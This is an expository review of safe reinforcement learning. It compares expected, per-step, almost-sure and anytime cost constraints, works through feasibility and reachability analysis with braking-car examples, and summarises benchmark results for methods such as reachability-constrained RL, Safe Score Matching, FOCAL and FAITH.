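# State-wise, almost-sure and per-step constraints in safe reinforcement learning

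## What it means for a constraint to hold at every step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may cause. Most of that work limits the average harm over many attempts. A smaller body of work requires the limit to hold at every step, or with probability one.

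The stricter requirement suits cases where a violation can't be repaired. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a self-driving car must not collide, and a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Neither limit depends on an average or on earlier events in the run.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the states and actions along it form a trajectory.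 The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is the return, and the ordinary aim is to maximise its expected value over $H$ steps, where $H$ may be infinite:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second number at each step, the cost $c_t = c(s_t,a_t)$, which measures harm or resource use. Because cost and reward stay separate, the designer need not decide how much reward a collision is worth. The agent solves

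$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the limit. In what follows costs are nonnegative unless the text says otherwise, and cost sums carry no discount, which keeps the comparisons simple.

### Six kinds of constraint

The CMDP uses only one of several ways to write the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven. These reduce to five if one ignores whether the cost is binary and whether the threshold changes over time. A sixth, the anytime constraint, comes from other work.

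**Expected total cost** is the CMDP constraint above. It averages over episodes and starting states, so several low-cost episodes can offset a high-cost one.

**Expected cost at each step** requires $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le w_t$ for every $t$. A policy can no longer concentrate its cost in one step, but the limit at each step still applies only to the average across episodes. Some papers that use the term "state-wise" constrain a similar expectation.

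**A bound on the probability of violation** requires the whole trajectory to stay among the safe states with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form. The words "for all $t$" belong inside the probability because a small risk at each step can accumulate over a run. If each step carried an independent 0.1% risk of violation, a run of 1,000 steps would contain at least one violation about 63% of the time.

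**An almost-sure budget** requires $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\sum_t c_t \le d] = 1$. The agent may incur some cost, but the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the budget $d$ must be zero.

**An anytime constraint** applies the budget to every running total. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \text{ for all } k \le H\right] = 1.$$

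**A limit on every transition** requires $c_t \le w$ at every step, with probability one. Each step satisfies or violates the limit on its own, with no accumulation across steps. Zhao and colleagues call a decision problem with this requirement a state-wise constrained MDP. In a common notation, used in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the requirement is $h(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$, where the constraint function $h$ is positive when the agent violates the constraint. Requiring each step to satisfy the constraint with probability one is equivalent to requiring all steps together to satisfy it with probability one, because a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero.

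### Which constraint implies which

| If a policy satisfies | it also satisfies | under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| almost-sure budget $d$ | expected total cost at most $d$ | always |
| limit $w$ on every transition | expected cost at most $w$ at each step | always |
| limit $w$ on every transition | almost-sure budget $Hw$ | finite $H$ |
| anytime budget $B$ | almost-sure budget $B$ | always |
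| almost-sure budget $B$ | anytime budget $B$ | nonnegative costs |
| expected number of unsafe steps at most $\delta$ | probability of any violation at most $\delta$ | no discounting |
| probability of any violation at most $\delta$ | expected number of unsafe steps at most $\delta$ | the episode ends at the first violation |

Most rows follow because if every value is at or below a ceiling, so is their average. When costs are nonnegative, the running total never falls, so an agent within budget at the end was within budget throughout. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) relies on this step. It can fail when costs can be negative, which McMahan and Zhu allow. In their example, a vehicle's cost is the fuel it burns, its budget is the tank's capacity, and refuelling counts as negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the route burns 60 before a station that supplies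 30. The net total of 30 is within budget, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

The last two rows show why practitioners often replace a probability with an expected count. The chance that at least one bad event happens is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is the expected number of bad events. Limiting the expected count therefore limits the probability, and Wachi and colleagues call this substitution a conservative approximation. How conservative it is depends on how long the agent stays unsafe after a failure. If an agent enters the unsafe region in one episode out of 100 and spends 50 steps there, the probability of violation is 0.01 but the expected count is 0.5.

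*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) closes that gap by ending the episode at the first damage. The violation count is then zero or one, so its expected value equals the probability of violation. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that its probabilistic constraint cannot take an additive or average form. This seems right for a cost that depends only on the current state and action, but it no longer holds if the episode ends at the first violation or the state carries a flag that records one.

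Wachi and colleagues go further and argue that per-step constraints with time-varying thresholds are more general, because cumulative constraints can be converted into them. They use the remaining budget, $\eta_t = d - \sum_{k<t} c_k$. With nonnegative costs, the total stays within $d$ exactly when each step's cost stays within the remaining budget, $c_t \le \eta_t$. This equivalence is correct and useful, but $\eta_t$ depends on the costs already incurred on the trajectory (or, in the expected version, on the policy under evaluation), while their problem definitions give the thresholds as fixed numbers. Fixed numbers are not enough. Suppose a two-step episode has a budget of 1, and the agent can incur a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. The budget allows a cost of 1 at either step but not at both. Any fixed thresholds that allow a cost of 1 at either step must both be at least 1, so they also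 allow it at both steps. The conversion therefore works only if the threshold may depend on the history, which the agent must track in practice.

### Two policies with the same average

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a decision problem small enough to work out by hand. The agent has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode. The limit on damage is 5.

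One policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has 5 units of damage and a return of 5. The other policy is memoryless and goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is $\frac{5/6}{1/6} = 5$, and its average return is also 5. The two policies are equally good under the CMDP's expected-cost constraint.

Their episodes look quite different. For the second policy the chance of at least $k$ units of damage is $(5/6)^k$, which gives:

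| | Goes left exactly five times | Goes left with probability 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage | 5 | 5 |
| Average return | 5 | 5 |
| Episodes with damage above 5 | none | 33% |
| Episodes with damage above 10 | none | 13% |
| Episodes with damage above 20 | none | 2% |

Tightening the average limit makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. When the limit drops from 5 to 1, the second policy goes left with probability 1/2 and its average return falls from 5 to 1, but one episode in 64 still has more than 5 units of damage. No positive average limit brings that share to zero for this kind of policy, because it does not track past damage and can always go left again. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that an optimal policy under an expected-cost or probability constraint can violate an anytime budget by an arbitrary amount, and that shrinking the budget until the violations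 stop can reduce the reward by an arbitrary amount.

Cost can also vary between runs because they start from different positions, even if the policy is not random. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum with deterministic dynamics, using two standard methods for expected-cost constraints. The agents learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was within the limit, but individual runs from the less favourable positions exceeded it.

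### A limit of zero

The gap between the average and the single episode closes completely in one case, and it happens to be the case that most people have in mind when they speak of hard safety. Suppose costs are nonnegative and the limit is zero. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. Markov's inequality gives, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[C \ge \varepsilon] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]}{\varepsilon} = 0.$$

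So $C$ is zero with probability one, and since no cost is negative, every $c_t$ is zero too. The converse is immediate. When the limit is zero, the expected total, the expected cost at each step, the almost-sure budget, the anytime budget and the limit on every transition therefore all allow exactly the same policies. This also holds with discounting, as long as $\gamma$ is positive. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) states the equivalence, and Castellano and colleagues use it in a proof.

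Setting the cost to $\max(h(s_t), 0)$ turns any constraint of the form $h(s_t) \le 0$ into a zero-limit CMDP. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) defines its cost this way and describes the pointwise constraint as strictly stronger than the expected-cost one. That is true when the cost limit is positive, but the two constraints are equivalent when the limit is zero.

Yet methods built for expected cost do badly when the cost limit is zero. He and colleagues ran two of them in Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark in which robots move towards a goal among hazards. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that rises while the cost is over the limit. Average cost settled at 0.5 when that was the limit, but with a limit of zero, both methods kept violating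 the constraint after they had converged.

The formulation admits only policies that never violate the constraint, so any violations must come from optimisation or estimation, and there are reasons to suspect both. With a yes-or-no cost, the agent gets no signal until it has entered the hazard. Violations also become rare in the data as the policy improves. If one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, a batch of 100 episodes will contain none about 90% of the time. In a Lagrangian method, the weight on the cost changes according to the difference between the measured cost and the limit. When the limit is zero, this difference is never negative, so the weight can rise but cannot fall.

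Follow-up experiments by He and colleagues fit this reading. When they lowered the limit to −1, which no policy can satisfy, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian did not change. They then assigned a cost to every step that brought the agent closer to a hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept most of its reward. Part of this improvement comes from the new cost forbidding more than the original did. Finally, they searched automatically for an extra cost function, using a network with 41 parameters, and reported zero violations after convergence in all their test environments. The network's output is always slightly above zero, so no policy can exactly satisfy the combined constraint under a zero limit. The extra cost seems to help optimisation by steadily pushing the agent away from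 hazards.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Everything so far describes a single, fixed policy, but learning produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where the last policy satisfies the constraint, from safety during training, where every policy in the sequence does. Safety after convergence may be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator and moves to hardware afterwards, but a robot that learns on the factory floor needs safety during training.

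This choice is independent of the kind of constraint, although in practice the two usually go together. In Wachi and colleagues' table of methods, nine of the ten entries for an almost-sure limit at each step are marked as guaranteeing safety during training, compared with only one of the online methods for expected total cost. The method of Sootla and colleagues aims at an almost-sure budget, but they state that it does not address violations during training.

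Whether a method is classified as safe during training depends on which assumptions the reviewer accepts. Wachi and colleagues classify RL-CBF, a 2019 method that corrects the agent's actions using a partly known model of the system, as safe during training. Zhao and colleagues classify it as safe after convergence and stress that its guarantee depends heavily on the known part of the model and on well-calibrated estimates of the rest. Stronger guarantees generally require more prior knowledge, either a safe subset of behaviour known in advance or a safe initial policy from which the agent can expand carefully.

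### Three views on how to meet the requirement

Researchers disagree about where in the system the constraint should act. Some think the designer should first work out the feasible set, the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out why this is needed: a state can satisfy the constraint now and still lead to a violation later. Others train the policy to satisfy the constraint, so that it chooses safe actions itself. Still others let the policy propose any action and put a mechanism between the policy and the environment that replaces or rules out unsafe actions before they take effect.

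## States that are safe now but cannot be kept safe

The reason to work out the feasible set before optimising reward is that a violation often follows from a decision made many steps earlier, and no action after that decision takes effect can prevent it. In such cases, a check on the current state and a penalty at the moment of violation both come too late, although training can slowly carry the penalty's effect back to earlier states. A designer who knows the feasible set can restrict the agent at the last step where a restriction still helps.

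### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is at distance $x$ from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most $b$ metres per second every second. Under full braking the car stops after $v/b$ seconds, and its average speed over that time is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/2b$ metres. The car can avoid the wall exactly when

$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 10 m/s with $b = 5$ m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop. When it is 8 m from the wall, it still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but even under full braking it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at 4.5 m/s. If it had been travelling at a steady 10 m/s, it passed the last point at which it could have stopped only 0.2 seconds ago.

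Every state with $x > 0$ is in the allowed set, but the feasible set contains only the states with enough room to stop. The doomed states are those in the allowed set but not in the feasible set. At a given speed, they cover a range of positions whose length grows with the square of the speed, from 2.5 m at 5 m/s to 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s.

A check that looks only a short way ahead misses some doomed states. At 10 m/s, the car can avoid the wall for the next half second from anywhere beyond 4.4 m. To catch every doomed state at that speed, a check must look two seconds ahead, which is the full stopping time. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this effect with a controller that plans five steps ahead in an emergency-braking task. The controller's early plans are short-sighted, and by the fourth step it is braking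 as hard as it can but can no longer avoid violating the constraint.

They also prove that loosening the constraint used for planning shrinks the region in which the planning problem is certain to stay solvable, as long as that constraint is no stricter than the real one. A looser constraint allows more states now, but it also allows actions that leave the controller with no safe option later. An overly strict constraint shrinks the region too, because it excludes states that were fine. The size of the region also affects reward, because a policy can be optimal only if the region in which it stays safe contains the optimal trajectories.

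### The worst moment ahead

Few systems have a stopping-distance formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, replaces the formula with a value function. For now, assume that each action has exactly one outcome. The reachability value of a policy is the worst value of the constraint function along its trajectory, and the optimal value is the smallest that any policy can achieve:

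$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t) \ \text{ with } s_0 = s, \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

The feasible set consists of the states with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. For the car, let $h = -x$, and suppose the car can pass through the wall, so that $h$ becomes positive beyond the wall's surface. Full braking gives the best outcome, so $V_h^* = v^2/2b - x$. At 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, $h$ is −8, so the car satisfies the constraint now, but $V_h^*$ is 2 because even with full braking the car would stop 2 m beyond the surface.

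The worst moment comes either now or later. This gives a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the value of the next state $s'$:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h^*(s')\right\}.$$

Full braking leaves the car's value unchanged, and anything weaker raises it. A car at 10 m/s and 10 m from the wall has a value of 0, and coasting for 0.2 seconds raises the value to 2. At 40 m the value is −30, and the car can coast for three seconds before it has to brake. The agent needs the safest action only at the edge of the feasible set. Inside the set it can pursue reward, so a hard constraint need not make it overly cautious.

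The traditional way to compute the value is to divide the state space into a grid and apply the equation repeatedly, working backwards from the violations. This requires a model of the system, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of such grids at about six dimensions. Beyond that, researchers estimate the value with neural networks, usually while the policy is still learning, so they no longer determine which states are feasible before optimizing reward.

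### What discounting distorts

The Bellman equation above can have more than one solution, which is a problem for learning. Suppose a parked car has $h = -1$ and stays where it is. The equation becomes $V = \max\{-1, V\}$, which holds for every $V \geq -1$. If a network starts with an estimate of 5, it classifies the parked car as bound to violate the constraint, and no update corrects the error.

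Fisac and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discounted version:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\}.$$

The equation for the parked car now has exactly one solution, −1. More generally, each update shrinks the distance between any two candidate value functions to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so repeated updates converge to a single value function, which approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

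For any $\gamma$ below 1, however, the answer is biased towards the present. The right-hand side mixes in the current $h(s)$, which is never larger than the maximum beside it, so the discounted value never exceeds the true one. The bias therefore runs in the dangerous direction: every feasible state still passes, but some doomed states pass as well. For the car at 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the exact discounted values put the boundary here:

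| Discount factor | Shortest distance that counts as feasible | Speed at impact from there, under full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | 10.0 m | 0 m/s |
| 0.99 | 9.3 m | 2.6 m/s |
| 0.9 | 5.2 m | 6.9 m/s |

With a yes-or-no constraint, discounting limits how far ahead an unavoidable violation can make a state count as infeasible. Let $h$ be −1 in allowed states and $M$ in violating ones. If a violation is unavoidable in exactly $k$ steps, the discounted value is $(M+1)\gamma^k - 1$. With $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is negative when the violation is 69 or more steps away, so the state counts as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable. Raising $M$ to 25 keeps the value positive for violations up to 324 steps away.

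*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* avoids this shift with a different risk value. Let $u(s)$ be a measure of present danger that is zero in allowed states and rises towards 1 as the violation grows. The risk value satisfies

$$F^\pi(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}\left[F^\pi(s')\right].$$

Unrolling this over time gives a sum of nonnegative terms, which is zero only if every term is zero. For a deterministic system and policy, $F^\pi$ is therefore zero on exactly the states from which that policy stays safe forever, whatever the discount factor. The difficulty returns when a network has to learn $F^\pi$, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation 300 steps away contributes at most 0.05, which the network must distinguish from zero. In practice, the method sets the boundary at a small positive value instead of zero. In an emergency-braking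 task, the resulting policy stayed feasible in every state tested, with an average gap of 1.05% to the optimum.

### When the next state is random

If an action can have several outcomes, a state is feasible in the almost-sure sense only if some policy avoids violations with probability one. With finitely many states, backward induction finds the others. Let $U_0$ be the states that violate the constraint. In each round, add every state in which all actions carry some chance of moving into the set:

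$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \left\{s : P(U_k \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for every action } a\right\}.$$

The set stops growing after at most as many rounds as there are states. Every state outside the final set has an action with zero probability of entering the set, and an agent that always picks such an action never violates the constraint. From a state in $U_k$, every policy has a positive probability of violating the constraint within $k$ steps.

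A robot stands on a row of cells at the top of a staircase, where entering cell 0 means falling. The floor is wet in cells 1 and 2, and every action there has a 1% chance of making the robot slide one cell towards the stairs. The first round adds cell 1 to the set, because any action there may end in cell 0. The second round adds cell 2, because any action there may end in cell 1. Cell 3 is never added, because it is dry and the robot can stand still in it. The result would be the same if the chance of sliding were one in a billion, because the rule depends only on whether a bad outcome is possible. If the whole floor were wet, every cell would join the set, however far from the stairs.

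The rule assumes that chance always produces the worst possible outcome. Ganai and colleagues define reachability similarly, using a disturbance that works against the controller, and they warn that this can be too conservative when disturbances are random. Most learning methods avoid the issue by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome. In Ganai and colleagues' table of the main works, five of the seven model-free methods make this assumption.

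If the assumption is false, training reintroduces the average, because a network trained by least squares learns the mean of its targets. Suppose an allowed state leads to a safe future ($h = -1$ throughout) with probability 99% and to a violation ($h = 1$) with probability 1%. The mean is −0.98 (ignoring discounting), so the state counts as feasible although no action rules out a violation. If violations have $h = 25$ instead, the mean is positive only when their probability exceeds 1 in 26, or about 4%.

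### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

Early work that learned reachability values produced policies that only maximised safety. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) added reward to the objective. The policy should maximise return subject to $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$ when it starts from a feasible state, but ignore return and minimise the worst future violation when it starts from an infeasible one.

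They constrain the value of the current policy, $V_h^\pi$, rather than the optimal value $V_h^*$. Solving for $V_h^*$ yields the safest policy, which would brake long before it had to. The current policy's value satisfies a simpler equation with no minimum over actions, $V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s), V_h^\pi(s')\}$, and it can be learned alongside a policy that also seeks reward. However, the feasible set then depends on a policy that is still changing. The set starts small and grows with training.

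One round of training has four updates:

1. The reward critic, a network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ after an action, moves towards its usual target.
2. The safety critic estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst future $h$ after an action. It moves towards the right-hand side of Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation, with the current policy's next action in place of the safest one.
3. The policy moves to reduce $-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,Q_h(s,\pi(s))$, where $\lambda(s)$ is a weight on safety that depends on the state.
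4. The weight $\lambda(s)$ rises where $Q_h$ is positive and falls towards zero where it is negative.

The fourth update removes the need to know the feasible set in advance. In an infeasible state, no policy can reduce $Q_h$ to zero, so the weight rises until it reaches a large cap. The safety term then far outweighs the reward, and the policy minimises the worst violation. In a feasible state, the weight can settle at a finite value.

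Yu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a policy that satisfies the constraint from every feasible starting state, and smooth networks. It also requires the critics to learn fastest and the safety weight slowest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use continuous states and approximations that fall outside these conditions.

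In the first experiment, a point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. Under full braking, a point moving outwards at speed $v$ travels a distance of $v^2$ before it stops, so the correct feasible set is known. The learned feasible set closely matched a numerical solution, while a planner with a barrier condition on its actions produced a smaller set.

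In the second task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. Over five runs, the reachability method learned to stay within the band and track the circle closely inside it. A barrier-based method also avoided violations, but it flew only horizontally, because its hand-picked settings classed the allowed states as unsafe whenever the quadrotor was climbing or descending. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between the two methods. A method with an expected-cost constraint and one with a fixed penalty both earned more reward but broke the altitude limits.

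Yu and colleagues also tested the method in Safety Gym, on robots with up to 112 sensor readings and 12 action dimensions. It had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were at least as high as those of the other constrained methods. They claim safety only for the trained policy. During training, the method explores the edge of the feasible set, which causes more violations early on.

Later reruns by competing teams suggest that the balance between reward and safety weight is fragile. Li and colleagues trained an off-policy version, which reuses old data, on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks that limit a robot's speed. They compared it with their own Safe Score Matching. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit, and the figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs:

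| Task | Measure | Reachability constrained RL | Safe Score Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Reward | 5014 ± 3781 | 2754 ± 13 |
| HalfCheetah | Cost | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Swimmer | Reward | 75 ± 57 | 45 ± 6 |
| Swimmer | Cost | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |

On HalfCheetah, the older method broke the limit at almost every step in two of its five runs. The average over all five does not show that the method either worked or failed completely in each run.

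### One objective per state

Several methods from 2026 keep Yu and colleagues' division between feasible and infeasible states but drop the learned weight. In these methods, the safety critic classifies the state, and the policy then follows a single objective.

In Safe Score Matching, the policy aims for the following distribution over actions, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly it prefers better ones:

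$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\alpha Q(s,a)} & \text{if } s \text{ is feasible and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is feasible and } Q_h(s,a) > 0,\\ e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)} & \text{if } s \text{ is infeasible.}\end{cases}$$

This distribution can have several peaks. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe, while any average of the two leads to a crash. Many policies use a bell curve around a single preferred action, so they must either pick one side or put probability on actions that hit the obstacle. Li and colleagues instead use a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. From nearly identical starting points, their trained quadrotor sometimes passed the obstacles on the left and sometimes on the right.

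The experiments covered two quadrotor tasks and a simulated F-16 that had to hold a low altitude. The method had the lowest tracking error on the first quadrotor task, the lowest final error on the second, and the highest stabilisation rate on the F-16. The safety results were less consistent. On the second quadrotor task and the F-16, the states that its critic labelled safe were truly safe more often than with any other method. On the first quadrotor task, whose path keeps approaching the altitude limits, it labelled the fewest states safe. An older reachability method labelled more states safe there, and its labels were right more often.

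The critic's estimate of whether a state is feasible also depends on how thoroughly the program searches for a safe action. Safe Score Matching compares only a few candidate actions, not every possible action. On the second quadrotor task, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 removed the observed violations but worsened the tracking.

### Learning the feasible set from recorded data

Offline methods learn only from a fixed set of recorded runs. They come closest to finding the feasible set first, because they can train the safety critic separately from the policy. FISOR, by Zheng and colleagues (2024), introduced this approach with a diffusion policy. FOCAL, presented by Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, replaced the diffusion policy with a network that produces an action in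 one pass.

The Bellman equation takes the minimum danger over all possible next actions, which is unreliable when learning from recorded data. A network may underestimate the danger of an action that nobody ever tried, and the minimum would then select that action. Both methods avoid the search over all actions by training the state's value towards the low end of the danger estimates for actions in the data, penalising overestimates more than underestimates. A state therefore counts as feasible only if the recorded behaviour contains a way to stay safe.

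FOCAL then trains its policy to stay close to the recorded actions while favouring higher return in feasible states and lower danger in infeasible ones. It discards transitions that pair a feasible state with an unsafe action. At deployment, it generates several candidate actions, drops those the safety critic classifies as unsafe, and picks the remaining action with the highest estimated return. If none remain, it takes the least dangerous candidate.

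Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded runs with simulated robots and cars. Only FOCAL and FISOR stayed within the cost limit on every task. The next table shows averages for the three task groups. A reward of 1 matches the best recorded run and a cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Task group | FISOR reward | FOCAL reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL cost |
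|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

FOCAL was also faster on a walking task, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps compared with about 18 for FISOR. But on the driving tasks, FOCAL gained no reward and came much closer to the limit.

These scores measure average cost per episode, which is a weaker test than the constraint that motivates the methods, safety at every state. A policy counts as safe on the benchmark if its average episode cost is at most 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. On one car task, FOCAL passes with an average cost of about 9 per episode. Its reported cost rounds to zero on 10 of the 26 tasks, and FISOR's does on 7. Keswani and colleagues state that the results do not show constraint satisfaction at every state.

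### Separating safety from the task

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, go further and remove safety from the policy's objective altogether. A task policy proposes an action and a second network, the filter, corrects it before the robot carries it out. The filter learns to minimise

$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\{Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta,\ 0\},$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the corrected one and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the safety critic considers unsafe. This critic estimates the optimal value, with a separate backup policy supplying the safest next action. The task policy trains on reward alone but with the filter in place, so it learns to plan around the corrections. If the filter were perfect, the best return through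 it would equal the best return of any safe policy. The learned filter only approximates this.

Their first test is another braking problem. A point must stay between −1 and 1, its acceleration is at most 1, and the reward pulls it towards −2 or 2. Starting positions and velocities are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The braking formula predicts that one start in twelve is infeasible, or about 341 of the 4,096 test episodes, and Zhang and colleagues counted 350. It also predicts that perfect braking from those starts overshoots the limit by 0.15 on average. FAITH's mean overshoot was 0.1499, the same as for a controller built from the exact solution. FAITH had no violations from feasible starts, and its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the exact controller.

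In the same test, safety was still sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. With the maximum $\lambda$ at half its chosen value, 99.99% of episodes were safe, but at a quarter only 0.01% were. The weight now balances small corrections against safe ones in the filter, instead of reward against safety in the task policy.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints, walking near regions that stand for people. Each method ran 4,096 episodes:

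| Controller | Safe episodes when walking | Return when walking | Safe episodes after a push | Return after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the strictest barrier filter and earned as much return as the looser one. The robot could always have stayed safe by standing still, so the learned controller caused the two or so unsafe episodes out of 4,096. After a push, FAITH led the strictest filter by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance at this sample size.

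### When no safe action is left

The push task also shows what a policy can do outside the feasible set. FAITH's return is lower there because it is designed to make the robot fall away from the protected region when it can't both stay upright and keep clear. The filter's formula produces this behaviour without a separate emergency mode. If every action is unsafe, the penalty applies to all of them, and a large $\lambda$ favours the action with the smallest predicted peak harm. In the episodes where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion into the region averaged 0.153 m with FAITH, 0.165 m with the best barrier filter and 0.253 m without a filter. The first two are close given how much the episodes vary.

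The usual approach in infeasible states is to minimise the worst future $h$, which is clearly better than giving up. A car that is 8 m from the wall and cannot stop in time hits it at 4.5 m/s under full braking, at 7.7 m/s under half braking and at 10 m/s if it coasts. But the agent reduces only the harm that $h$ measures. If $h$ is the distance to a solid wall, all three crashes have the same worst $h$, because the car stops at the surface each time. The humanoid's $h$ measures how far the robot intrudes into the region, not how hard it hits anyone, and Zhang and colleagues list impact and injury among the things they did not evaluate.

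The yes-or-no constraint in FISOR and FOCAL has a related problem. Both methods set $h$ to −1 in allowed states and 25 in violating ones. Once a violation is unavoidable, the worst future $h$ is 25 whatever the agent does, so the undiscounted value is the same for every action. With discounting, later violations give lower values, so the policy learns to postpone the violation, which may or may not make it less severe.

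Minimising peak harm also gives no incentive to recover once the peak has passed. Suppose a quadrotor hovers one metre above its altitude limit. The worst violation is one metre whether it descends at once or stays there forever, so both choices have the same value, with or without discounting. Li and colleagues call their infeasible objective a recovery branch but state that it does not guarantee recovery. The two choices do differ in the risk value $F^\pi$, which accumulates danger over time. If the present danger is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an immediate return to lasting safety gives a value of 0.5, while staying above the limit gives 0.99.

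## Tracking what is left of a safety budget

A feasible set over ordinary states is enough when the constraint depends only on the system's current state. Whether an agent can stay within a budget on total cost also depends on the past, because two agents in the same state may have accumulated different costs. One way to train a policy under such a budget is to add the remaining budget to the state and then use an ordinary, unconstrained algorithm.

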